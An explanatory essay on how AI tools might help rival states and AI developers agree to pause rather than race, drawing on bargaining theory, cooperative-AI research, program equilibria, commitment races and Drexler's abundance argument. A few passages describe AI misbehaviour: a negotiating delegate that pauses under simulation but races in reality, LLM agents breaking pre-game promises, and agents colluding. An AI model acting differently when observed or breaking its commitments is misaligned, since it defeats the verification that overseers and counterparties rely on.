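# Proposals for AI tools that help states and AI developers reach agreements

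## Why do parties who would all gain from an agreement fail to reach one?

Researchers in the cooperative-AI programme, the engineer Eric Drexler and, since 2025, a looser group of writers argue that AI systems could help states and AI developers reach agreements that they now fail to reach, above all agreements to develop advanced AI more cautiously. In one of the newest proposals, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought calls for faster development of tools for automated negotiation, treaty verification, and monitoring that keeps private data private.

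A coordination tool is an AI system that separate parties use to find, make, check or keep an agreement. Most of the proposals are for bounded AI systems, which complete a defined task with limited scope, time and resources and then stop. A system's principal is the person, company or state it acts for.

Whether AI tools would help parties reach agreements depends on why agreements fail. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to having no agreement. If the range is empty, there is nothing to negotiate. If it is not empty and the parties still fail to agree, some obstacle is preventing them. The bottleneck is the obstacle that currently prevents agreement and would still prevent it if the others were removed.

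Whether everyone gains from an agreement depends on who counts as a party. On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged deal to slow down, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that a joint slowdown would reduce what subscribers get for their money. If they are right, a slowdown could benefit all four companies while harming their customers.

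### Bargains that rational states miss

The best-known account of failed bargains concerns war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting harms both sides. Both would have been better off agreeing to the war's eventual settlement beforehand and avoiding the losses from fighting.

His example is two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. If they fight, each pays $20 for an even chance at the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, and both do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 than by fighting. In general, suppose state A wins a war with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of the prize. A expects *p* − *c*A from fighting and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*B, so both prefer any peaceful settlement that gives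 A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, so a range exists whenever war costs anything. The result assumes that the stakes can be divided, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently.

What, then, keeps states from settling somewhere in the range? Fearon gave three answers, though he had little faith in the last.

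One reason is that each side has private information and a motive to misstate it. If each of the two people is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Rational people with the same evidence should not hold such conflicting beliefs, so at least one must know something the other does not. They cannot easily settle this by talking, because each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, and so neither has much reason to believe the other. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved, while the Tsar's advisers thought Japan would not dare attack and made no real concessions. The Russians would have discounted any announcement by Japan of its strength, and Japan could not explain how it meant to win without spoiling the plan.

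Commitment problems arise even when everybody knows everything. Fearon pictured two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings sustain cooperation in many other settings, but they do not help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed. In the $100 example, suppose that striking first raises the chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, so that each side could expect $60 from a surprise attack. Many splits would still leave both sides better off than a war, but none would hold, because no split gives both of them $60.

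Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often so extreme, and found preventive war more important in practice. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. This argument applies fairly easily to AI if one expects the first developer of a very capable system to gain a large military lead. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's framework to AI in this way, and claims that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

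The remaining explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. In the dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War, for example, only one prince could take the Spanish throne. Fearon was not much persuaded by this explanation, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because even when drawing lots would be less destructive than war, the loser of the draw can still start one.

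Fearon deliberately set aside leaders who misjudge their own interests and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the harm. Neither problem can safely be ignored when the parties are companies and governments.

### What bargaining costs

Another obstacle is the cost of bargaining itself, which the economist Ronald Coase examined in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He discussed a London confectioner whose machinery was so noisy that the doctor next door could not use his new consulting room. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that the two men could still have made a deal. The confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise if the machinery earned him more than it cost the doctor. Had the confectioner won in court, the doctor might have paid him to stop. If bargaining were free, the machinery would run only if it earned the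 confectioner more than it cost the doctor, whoever won the case.

Coase's real point was that bargaining has costs. Somebody has to find the other party, state terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. A deal goes ahead only when the gains exceed these costs, and Coase thought they were high enough to prevent many deals. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, quoted Carl Dahlman's now familiar grouping of them: search and information, bargaining and decision, policing and enforcement. Antitrust law adds to the costs for AI companies, since even a conversation between rivals about slowing down carries legal risk. Huamani reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that it would help if the US government mediated such talks or at least enabled them.

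AI would most obviously help by lowering the costs Coase described. If software can search, draft and inspect very cheaply, deals that were not worth the trouble become worth making. Cheap bargaining would have done little for Japan in 1904, though, because Russia could too easily disbelieve its messages, however little they cost to send.

### Six possible bottlenecks

Fearon and Coase explain most of the ways an agreement between AI developers or states can fail. It can also fail because the parties are mistaken about their interests or have no interest in common.

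1. The parties cannot search the possible deals. On 30 November 2026 Amodei called for risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators inside AI companies and a gap of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) sets out both plans. They differ in kind, and the parties could combine them in many ways. Five measures with four possible settings each already make 1,024 packages, and every company will rank them differently.

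2. The parties hide or misstate what they know. Also on 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that models it had not released had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. A rival negotiating a pause a week earlier would have had to guess at what those models could do. A developer in the lead may prefer to look ordinary, and one that has fallen behind may prefer to look close.

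3. The parties cannot check compliance. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next flagship model, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If a rival had agreed to match that pause, each company would have needed some way to tell the other's permitted experiments from the start of the forbidden run. States have the same trouble. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but in the statements that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, neither side mentioned a means of checking.

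4. The parties cannot bind their future selves. Six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House in September 2026. At a later meeting they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said that they "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Suppose the auditors do excellent work. Everyone could then watch a company walk away from the accord, and nobody could stop it. Amodei's answer is that only law can secure compliance from everyone.

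5. The parties do not see that they would gain. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to still more capable systems would endanger the United States on the very assumptions that make racing look attractive. If they are right, supporters of a race have misread their own interests.

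6. The parties would not in fact gain. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that Amodei's rules impose fixed costs which large companies can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot. If so, the small firms are correct to refuse, and a better negotiating tool would only bring them to their refusal sooner.

The last two are hard to tell apart from outside, because a party that overlooks its gain and a party that has none both refuse to agree. Better information might change the first party's mind, but it would give the second more reason to refuse. Fearon's proof that a bargaining range exists relies on war destroying something that both sides value. The proof does not apply to AI development, because a developer that expects to profit from racing, and to survive it, may see no shared loss to avoid.

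### Pause or race

A small game helps show how these obstacles differ. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 12 |
| **A races** | A gets 12, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to pause or race. If B pauses, A gets 10 by pausing and 12 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 4 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 4 each, although a joint pause would have given them 10 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer has misunderstood or hidden anything. Both know that the joint pause is a Pareto improvement on the race, so they would learn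 nothing new from a tool that pointed this out. Each lacks a reason to believe that the other will stay paused, since switching to racing would raise the other's payoff from 10 to 12.

In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On 12 September, the heads of the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Any of them could in theory have slowed down alone at any time, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from Trump among the obstacles.

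If B values the joint pause at 3 instead of 10, perhaps because B is behind and a pause would keep it there, the pause is worse for B than the 4 it still gets if both race. The bargaining range for a plain pause is then empty, and B should refuse one even if inspectors could see everything and a court could punish every breach.

A joint pause might still work if A can transfer value to B. A gains 6 by moving from the joint race to the joint pause and B loses 1, so any payment from A to B of more than 1 and less than 6 makes both better off. But if A also values the joint pause at only 3, no payment would make both better off. Outsiders cannot tell from public statements which case holds, since a developer that privately values the joint pause at 3 can endorse a slowdown as warmly as one that values it at 10.

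### The race as a trust dilemma

Some analysts think the table above overstates the temptation to race. Katzke and Futerman consider a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They assume for the sake of argument that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. On those assumptions, they argue, winning alone is worth less than joint restraint, because racing could provoke an attack by the rival, end with the winner losing control of what it built, or concentrate power so heavily that the winner's own political system would not survive.

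In the table, that means replacing the lone racer's 12 with, say, 8. If B pauses, A now gets more by pausing (10) than by racing (8). If B races, A still gets more by racing (4) than by pausing (1). This is a trust dilemma, in which each side would pause if it were sure the other would pause, and race if it were sure the other would race. A penalty of 4 on whoever breaks the pause would produce the same table.

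With these numbers, pausing is the better bet for A if it thinks B is more than 60 percent likely to pause. The payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's own example are further apart. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Pausing is then the better bet if the chance that the other state will pause is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, could work even if it is far from perfect. They expect less from commitments, because they doubt that any realistic promise between states can outweigh a threat to survival.

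They also give an example of how a race can start among states that fear it. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because that is the smaller risk. But if a treaty it can verify lowers the chance of China building to below 10 percent, the United States should prefer to wait.

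Fearon discussed the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, long before anyone applied it to AI. He thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve it if coordination were their only problem, since they could just talk. So if Katzke and Futerman have the payoffs right, it is a little puzzling that talking has not been enough. A likely reason is that neither side can see the other's payoffs. A state that would get 12 from racing alone has an incentive to claim that it would get only 8, because if the other side believes this and pauses, the first state gets 12 instead of 4.

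## What do cooperative-AI researchers propose, and can AI make promises credible?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems could help people, organisations and other AI systems reach arrangements that benefit them all. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, set out its agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They thought AI research had spent too much effort on games like chess, go and poker, in which one player can only gain what the other loses. They sorted papers roughly by keyword and found that this kind of pure conflict was the subject of about 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent work cited by machine-learning papers, compared with 2 percent of that cited by economics papers. Real situations are rarely pure conflict. Even among the simplest games, with two players and two choices each, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

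Cooperative-AI researchers take what each party wants as given, so their work is meant for cases where a good agreement exists but the parties fail to reach it.

### What the parties may lack

Dafoe and colleagues organise the field around four capabilities, and each makes up for a different lack.

Dafoe and colleagues call the first one understanding. Suppose two researchers are choosing between problems C and D. One strongly prefers C and would like company, while the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know the first's preference and picks D, both lose, even though they never disagreed. Dafoe and colleagues suggest AI systems that learn preferences from behaviour, and trusted AI advisers that help people foresee the consequences of their decisions. Such an adviser might help a government that has misjudged what it would gain from a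 race.

Understanding can also undermine cooperation. If two players know that they will play a prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, and both can reason all the way back from the last round, they will betray each other in the first. Players who reason less far ahead may go on cooperating.

Communication fails when the parties have no common vocabulary, when their channel is too narrow or slow, or when they have no reason to believe each other. AI can help with vocabulary, as machine translation already does. Slow communication was a problem during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow installed their hotline afterwards. Disbelief is harder to overcome, as Japan's position in 1904 showed. Dafoe and colleagues hope for rules that reward honesty, and for structured transparency, which reveals agreed facts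 to agreed parties while keeping the underlying data hidden.

A credible commitment is a promise that the other side has reason to expect you to keep when breaking it becomes tempting. Fearon's gunslingers had no way to make one. In the pause-or-race game, if B binds itself to pause whatever happens, A races and gets 12 instead of 10. But if B can bind itself to pause if and only if A pauses, A has to choose between 10 for a joint pause and 4 for a joint race, so it pauses. Only B has to make a commitment for both sides to pause.

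People already make conditional commitments. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two more examples, legal contracts and sellers' promises to match a competitor's price. Price matching can keep prices at the level a monopolist would choose, so a commitment that benefits the sellers may harm their customers.

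The remaining capability is institutions, which supply rules and often somebody to apply them. In some file-sharing networks, users began by refusing to share with people who did not share back, and designers later built the rule into the software by slowing the service for non-contributors. Dafoe and colleagues want AI to help design such rules, and point to systems that have already designed auctions. Between states, good design may not be enough, because a treaty drafted by a very capable AI system would still lack an outside enforcer. Barfuss et al., in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, observe that no single outside actor has the power to enforce cooperation on a global public good such as the climate.

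### Tools for people, or agents that deal with each other

Dafoe and colleagues wanted research both on AI systems that help people, such as two diplomats, understand each other and on AI systems that negotiate themselves. Dafoe and five co-authors called for both again in a comment in *Nature* the next year. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence needed its own science because it was unlikely to appear as a by-product of other AI research. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the comment in his Alignment Newsletter and divided its subject into cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between people with AI help. He felt best about AI that promotes cooperation among others, because he saw the most room for improvement there.

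Most of the research has studied artificial agents instead. Dafoe and colleagues wrote from the viewpoint of deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. They listed disarmament and nuclear war among the problems that better cooperation might ease, but said that these would not be the field's immediate focus. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* likewise describes cooperative AI largely in terms of groups of learning agents that have trouble discovering that cooperation benefits them.

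*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people exchanged messages with AI agents and then played social dilemma games with them. People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people. Agents with a fair persona closed that gap, but agents with a selfish or purely cooperative persona did not. Participants evidently trusted the fair agents even though nothing bound these agents to keep the promises they made before the game, and they broke some of them, as human players did.

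More recently, the field has turned to what can go wrong. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* credits the 2020 paper with inspiring the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit. Dafoe and colleagues had listed capabilities to build, but the foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), lists failures to prevent. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude.

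One of their experiments shows how easily coordination can fail. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, which have cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, compared with 31 of 40 for the specialised copies, even though each had learned a sound rule. Two governments that trained their negotiating systems separately could have a similar problem, although language-model negotiators would at least have time to communicate.

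Hammond and colleagues expect more capable AI to reduce failures of this innocent kind, but conflict may get worse because capable agents can pursue clashing aims more effectively. They acknowledge that they almost entirely neglected the benefits of multi-agent systems, including help with coordination. They do mention that AI could search for settlements, monitor agreements and mediate, but warn that the rivalry behind a conflict also pushes each side to use AI for its own advantage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts by other researchers, gives multi-agent risks their own category, though one expert thought of them more as a catalyst for other risks.

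The foundation has also paid for theoretical work on commitment, where the field's claims are the most exact.

### A program that pauses for its twin

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which players submit computer programs that act for them. A program's instructions are stored in a file that other programs can read, so a player can write a conditional promise into the program.

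Suppose developers A and B each submit a program that will decide whether to pause or race. A submits this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, pause. Otherwise, race.*

B can submit whatever it likes.

| B submits | A's program | B's program | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same program | pauses | pauses | 10 |
| "always race" | races | races | 4 |
| "always pause" | races | pauses | 1 |
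| any other program | races | pauses or races | at most 4 |

B does best by submitting the same program. This is also true for A, so neither gains by changing its program while the other keeps its own. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. In the original game, a developer that switched from pausing to racing gained 2 because the other could not respond. Now the other's program already contains the response, so a developer that switches loses 6. The arrangement works in a single round, without a court or concern for reputation.

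The two developers could still end up racing. If A submits "always race", B can do no better than race too, so a pair of such programs is also an equilibrium, and there are many others. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any combination of choices, including random ones, in which every player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the table, that minimum is 4. If A's program always pauses and B's tosses a coin to choose between pausing and racing, A gets 5.5 on average and B gets 11. This deal favors B, but both do better than in a race, and the programs can enforce it by racing if either developer departs from it. The developers still have to agree on which deal their programs will enforce.

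### Programs that do not have to match

The identical-program rule breaks easily. If B's engineers copy A's program but add a blank line, the texts differ, so both programs race and each developer gets 4 instead of 10. The same happens if two teams independently write the same rule in different words. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). They work in a tradition where each program bases its choice on what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

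One way to find out what a program does is to run it. A's program could simulate B's program and copy its choice. But if B's program does the same, A simulates B simulating A, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, got round this by adding a little unconditional generosity. In the pause-or-race game, his program could read:

*With a probability of 5 percent, pause. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and copy its choice.*

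If both developers submit such a program, each simulation has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 20 runs on average. It always ends in a pause, which each program above copies in turn until both developers pause in reality. This works even if two different teams wrote the code.

A developer that always races against this program gets 12 in 5 percent of cases and 4 in the rest. That averages 4.4, much less than the 10 it would get by not racing. Against such a developer, the generous program averages 3.85, slightly less than the 4 it would get by always racing.

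Another approach is for a program to reason about the other program without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) describes programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Löb's theorem, a result from logic, makes it possible for two such programs to cooperate even though each one's decision depends on the other's. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.

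Let P be the statement that both programs pause. If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and pause, which would make P true. The system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so each program finds a proof and pauses. Barasz and colleagues assumed an unlimited search. Critch (2019) extended the argument to programs that can only check proofs up to some length, if that limit is high enough.

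Small changes in wording can reverse the result. Two programs will both race, for example, if each is written to pause unless it can prove that the other will race. The same argument shows this, with P now the statement that both race. Yet this rule sounds friendlier than one that says to race unless the program can prove that the other will pause. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found several surprises of this kind and concluded that game theorists still understand such games poorly. Anyone who writes treaty terms into software should probably worry about such reversals.

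Mixing designs is less of a problem, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a simulating program and a proving program can cooperate with each other. But reading the other side's program does not guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lets players choose from eight programs in full view of each other. Of the 21 basic equilibria, 16 lead to certain cooperation, one leads to cooperation with a probability of 11/18, and four lead to no cooperation.

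Ensuring that the simulations eventually stop is harder with more than two players. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* solves that problem and also deals with players who need each other's private information before they can cooperate.

All of these results concern programs that are simple enough to analyse. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove much about how it will behave in a negotiation. Simulation looks more practical, but a government would have to give its rival a working copy of its AI delegate, the AI system that negotiates for it. The rival could then question the copy in private and learn the worst deal that the government would accept. The delegate might also be able to tell a simulation from the real decision, and pause in the simulation but race in reality. Oesterheld's programs cannot do this, because a simulated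 program receives exactly the same input as a real one.

### From programs to governments

In Tennenholtz's model, the programs' choices are always carried out. He notes in passing that the authority that carries them out need not be the computer running the programs. Between states, almost everything depends on that authority. Critch and colleagues, who apply the theory to institutions as well as software, also assume that each institution can fully see the other's true operating procedures.

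A government can violate both assumptions. It can show its rival one program and run another, replace the program after the inspection, or keep its laboratories working when the program's output is to pause. In the table, B gains 2 by ignoring its own program once A has paused. Unless something stops B from doing this, submitting the program binds it no more than a public statement would.

To bind itself, a government has to give up control of something it values. Dafoe and colleagues list automated contracts and tamper-resistant hardware as ways to enforce a promise without a central authority. Two developers might each deposit money with an AI system that pays a violator's deposit to the other party if it finds a breach. In the table's example, a deposit worth more than 2 would make it unprofitable to break the pause. But the system can take only what it already holds, and a state that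 expects a decisive military advantage from racing would accept losing almost any deposit. To stop a training run directly, an AI enforcer would need control of the chips or the electricity, and even then a government could send soldiers to seize the data centre.

Companies in the same country can make credible promises much more easily, because courts already enforce their contracts. AI could make those contracts cheaper to write and breaches easier to spot. States have no such court, so an AI system would also have to enforce their agreements, and states have the strongest reasons to keep the option of leaving them.

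A weaker kind of binding may be more realistic. Suppose a government can withdraw its system from a treaty, but withdrawal takes 90 days and the other side learns of it immediately. Arms-control treaties already use notice periods, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. The government would keep its sovereignty but lose the head start it could get by withdrawing without notice. If the rival's chance to respond lowers the payoff from racing alone to below 10, the game becomes a trust dilemma. This arrangement depends on reliable verification, since a government that can race in secret has no need to withdraw.

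Automatic enforcement can also make mistakes. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system when no human can intervene. An AI treaty enforcer could fail less dramatically. If it checks once a month, has a 5 percent chance each time of mistaking a permitted experiment for a forbidden one, and ends the pause after any alarm, the pause has a 46 percent chance of collapsing within a year even if nobody cheats. Human reviewers could dismiss false alarms, but a government that had cheated would press them to dismiss real ones too.

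AI systems may be better at making promises about their own conduct. Hammond and colleagues suggest that a system could credibly commit to erasing private information after using it, whereas people cannot forget at will and organisations leak information. A state might therefore tell an AI inspector things that it would not tell a foreign official. This would help protect the state's secrets, but the state could still break its own promise to pause.

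### Threats and the race to commit first

Anything that makes a promise believable can make a threat believable too. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, where victims are more likely to pay if the hacker can make a binding commitment to restore their files. They also worry that states with AI-controlled weapons could attach credible threats to complicated demands, and so use coercion more often.

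The pause-or-race game also allows extortion. Suppose B commits first by publishing a program. If A always pauses, the program tosses a coin to choose between pausing and racing; otherwise it always races. A averages 5.5 if it accepts and gets at most 4 if it refuses, so it accepts. Compared with a joint pause, B gains 1 on average and A loses 4.5. B could even race nearly two-thirds of the time, which would leave A with barely more than it gets when both race.

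A sees the same opportunity, so both have a reason to hurry. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. If checking what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Writers on the subject call this a commitment race. It resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless both do it.

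A commitment can also fail if the other side misreads it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player has always refused offers below $4. It may be building a reputation, or it may have bound itself to refuse, and the proposer can't tell which from its past behaviour. In the Alignment Newsletter's account, a proposer who is playing only once and assumes the motive is reputation would offer $1, and would get nothing if the other player had bound itself to refuse. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk proposed that AI agents first agree on what game they are playing, and break off if their accounts differ too much.

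Dafoe and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They suggested that commitments which need everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation over coercion more than commitments that one party can make alone. This seems right, and it favours treaty tools over systems that bind a single state, although it does not rule out threats made before the signing. They also argued that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They said this holds best when coercion only transfers wealth, and for destructive abilities they relied on deterrence, as with nuclear weapons. A commitment race is an awkward case for the argument, because two equally skilled parties that both commit to demanding 60 percent end up in the conflict they wanted to avoid.

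### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that makes them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, and the Center on Long-Term Risk now wants AI developers to keep the option open.

Its simplest example is a simulated war. In Fearon's $100 case, a fight is worth $30 to each side. Two AI delegates have both locked in a demand for $60, so normally they would fight. But suppose they agreed beforehand to simulate the fight if their demands clashed, and to honour the result. Each still has an even chance at the $100, but neither pays the $20 that a real fight would cost it, so each expects $50 instead of $30. Neither side has to lower its demand or agree on what a fair split would be. If their demands are compatible, the arrangement changes nothing.

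Simulated war works only if the loser accepts the result. Powell's point about drawing lots applies here, since a state that loses a simulated war can still start a real one. Simulated war is therefore a good, less dangerous way to settle disputes between parties that can already bind themselves, but it doesn't give other parties that ability.

The arrangement can also give both sides an incentive to demand more. Suppose each side can demand $40 or $60, and if both demand $40, they split the remainder and get $50 each. If two demands of $60 lead to a real fight, demanding $60 is better only when the other side is more than 50 percent likely to demand $40. If the fight is simulated, demanding $60 brings $10 more whatever the other side does. A party that makes modest demands could therefore lose by joining, because its rival would no longer have a reason to do the same.

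The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that each party make the same demand it would have made if the other had refused to take part. A party that joins on this condition bargains from no worse a position than if it had stayed out. But to rely on the condition, each side must be able to check what the other would have demanded in a situation that never arose. The parties could at least try this with an AI delegate by inspecting it or rerunning it with different inputs, but they could not rerun a cabinet meeting.

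The parties may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the bargaining problem in another form. The researchers have proved that parties will choose to take part under certain assumptions, such as that they commit independently of each other, and are now trying to relax those assumptions. They hope to use AI research assistants for some of the remaining questions, but have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material.

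## Why does Drexler expect AI to change what rivals want to agree on?

Eric Drexler expects AI to change what rivals want, whereas conditional programs and simulated wars help them get more of what they already want. In a 2018 talk in London, he argued that if rivals could see a thousandfold growth in resources coming, they would have little reason to fight over their shares. He calls this "Paretotopian goal alignment". "Paretotopian" combines "Pareto" and "utopia", and describes an outcome that leaves almost everyone much better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

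Drexler expects AI to greatly expand what people can build. He argues that if the total is about to become vastly larger, securing a decent share of it matters more than getting the bigger share. Nobody can be confident of winning a race for dominance, so a state that tries to take everything puts its decent share at risk. He also expects AI to make it feasible to build defences that rivals can verify, which would let a state stop racing without exposing itself to attack. But in his view, none of this changes policy unless governments understand it in advance.

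Drexler thinks the main obstacles are that governments do not recognise their options and that their institutions are slow to change course. He expects AI to help with negotiation, for instance by working out terms too intricate for people alone, but better bargaining would achieve little between governments that think the best agreement is technically impossible.

### How much more could people build?

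In *The Platform*, Drexler uses "implementation capacity" to mean the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems. He expects AI to speed up every stage. Software that generates designs shortens the early stages, and automation shortens the later ones. AI can also design specialised machinery that is faster and cheaper than robots. He gives the example of an existing type of assembly machine that makes more than 300 million items a year but can make only one product.

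Drexler's argument depends on how fast the economy expands as well as how much. The world economy has typically grown by about 3.5 percent a year, and at that rate a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years, which is further ahead than any government plans. The argument works only if the expansion happens within a period that today's decision-makers care about.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) examines the common claim that automated AI research will lead within a few years to spacecraft near the speed of light and swarms of solar collectors, and calls for harder thinking about what building them would take. Drexler's own forecasting record is another reason for caution. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read him for more than a decade, wrote a sympathetic guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. A reader commented that in 1995 Drexler had predicted complete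 molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and a large economy outside the solar system by 2026. Cotton-Barratt replied that he would consider the forecasts mostly a success if all of this happened in the next 30 years. The reader strongly doubted that more than one of them would come true by then.

Drexler now mostly avoids predicting dates and asks what would follow if the capabilities arrived. That is a fair way to argue, but a government deciding whether to join a race this year still needs some idea of when those capabilities might arrive.

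### What a larger total does to the temptation to grab

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler makes his central point with diagrams of two actors dividing a total. He assumes logarithmic utility, meaning every doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose A and B each hold 0.5 of a total of 1, the total then grows to 1,000, and each side values its holdings logarithmically. An equal split gives each side 500, a gain of ln(500/0.5) = 6.91. If A takes 90 percent instead, it gains ln(900/0.5) = 7.50. The extra 0.59 looks small next to the 6.91 that A could gain without a fight.

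But going from 0.5 to 0.9 with no growth is also worth ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, so under logarithmic utility, growth doesn't reduce the value of the larger share. It adds a big gain for both sides, which gives A a reason for restraint only if grabbing the larger share puts that gain at risk.

The table compares an equal split with an attempt to take 90 percent. The last two columns give the minimum chance of success A needs for the attempt to be the better choice.

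| Total grows to | Equal split is worth | 90% is worth | 10% is worth | If failure leaves A with its original 0.5 | If failure leaves A with 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 | any chance | 73% |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 41% | 73% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 80% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 92% | 73% |

If A loses all of the growth when a grab fails, Drexler is right that abundance discourages greed, and a tenfold expansion is enough to produce most of that effect. If A still gets the small share, growth makes no difference, because 90 percent is nine times as much as 10 percent whatever the total. But once the total has grown more than fivefold, even the party with 10 percent is richer than it was at the start.

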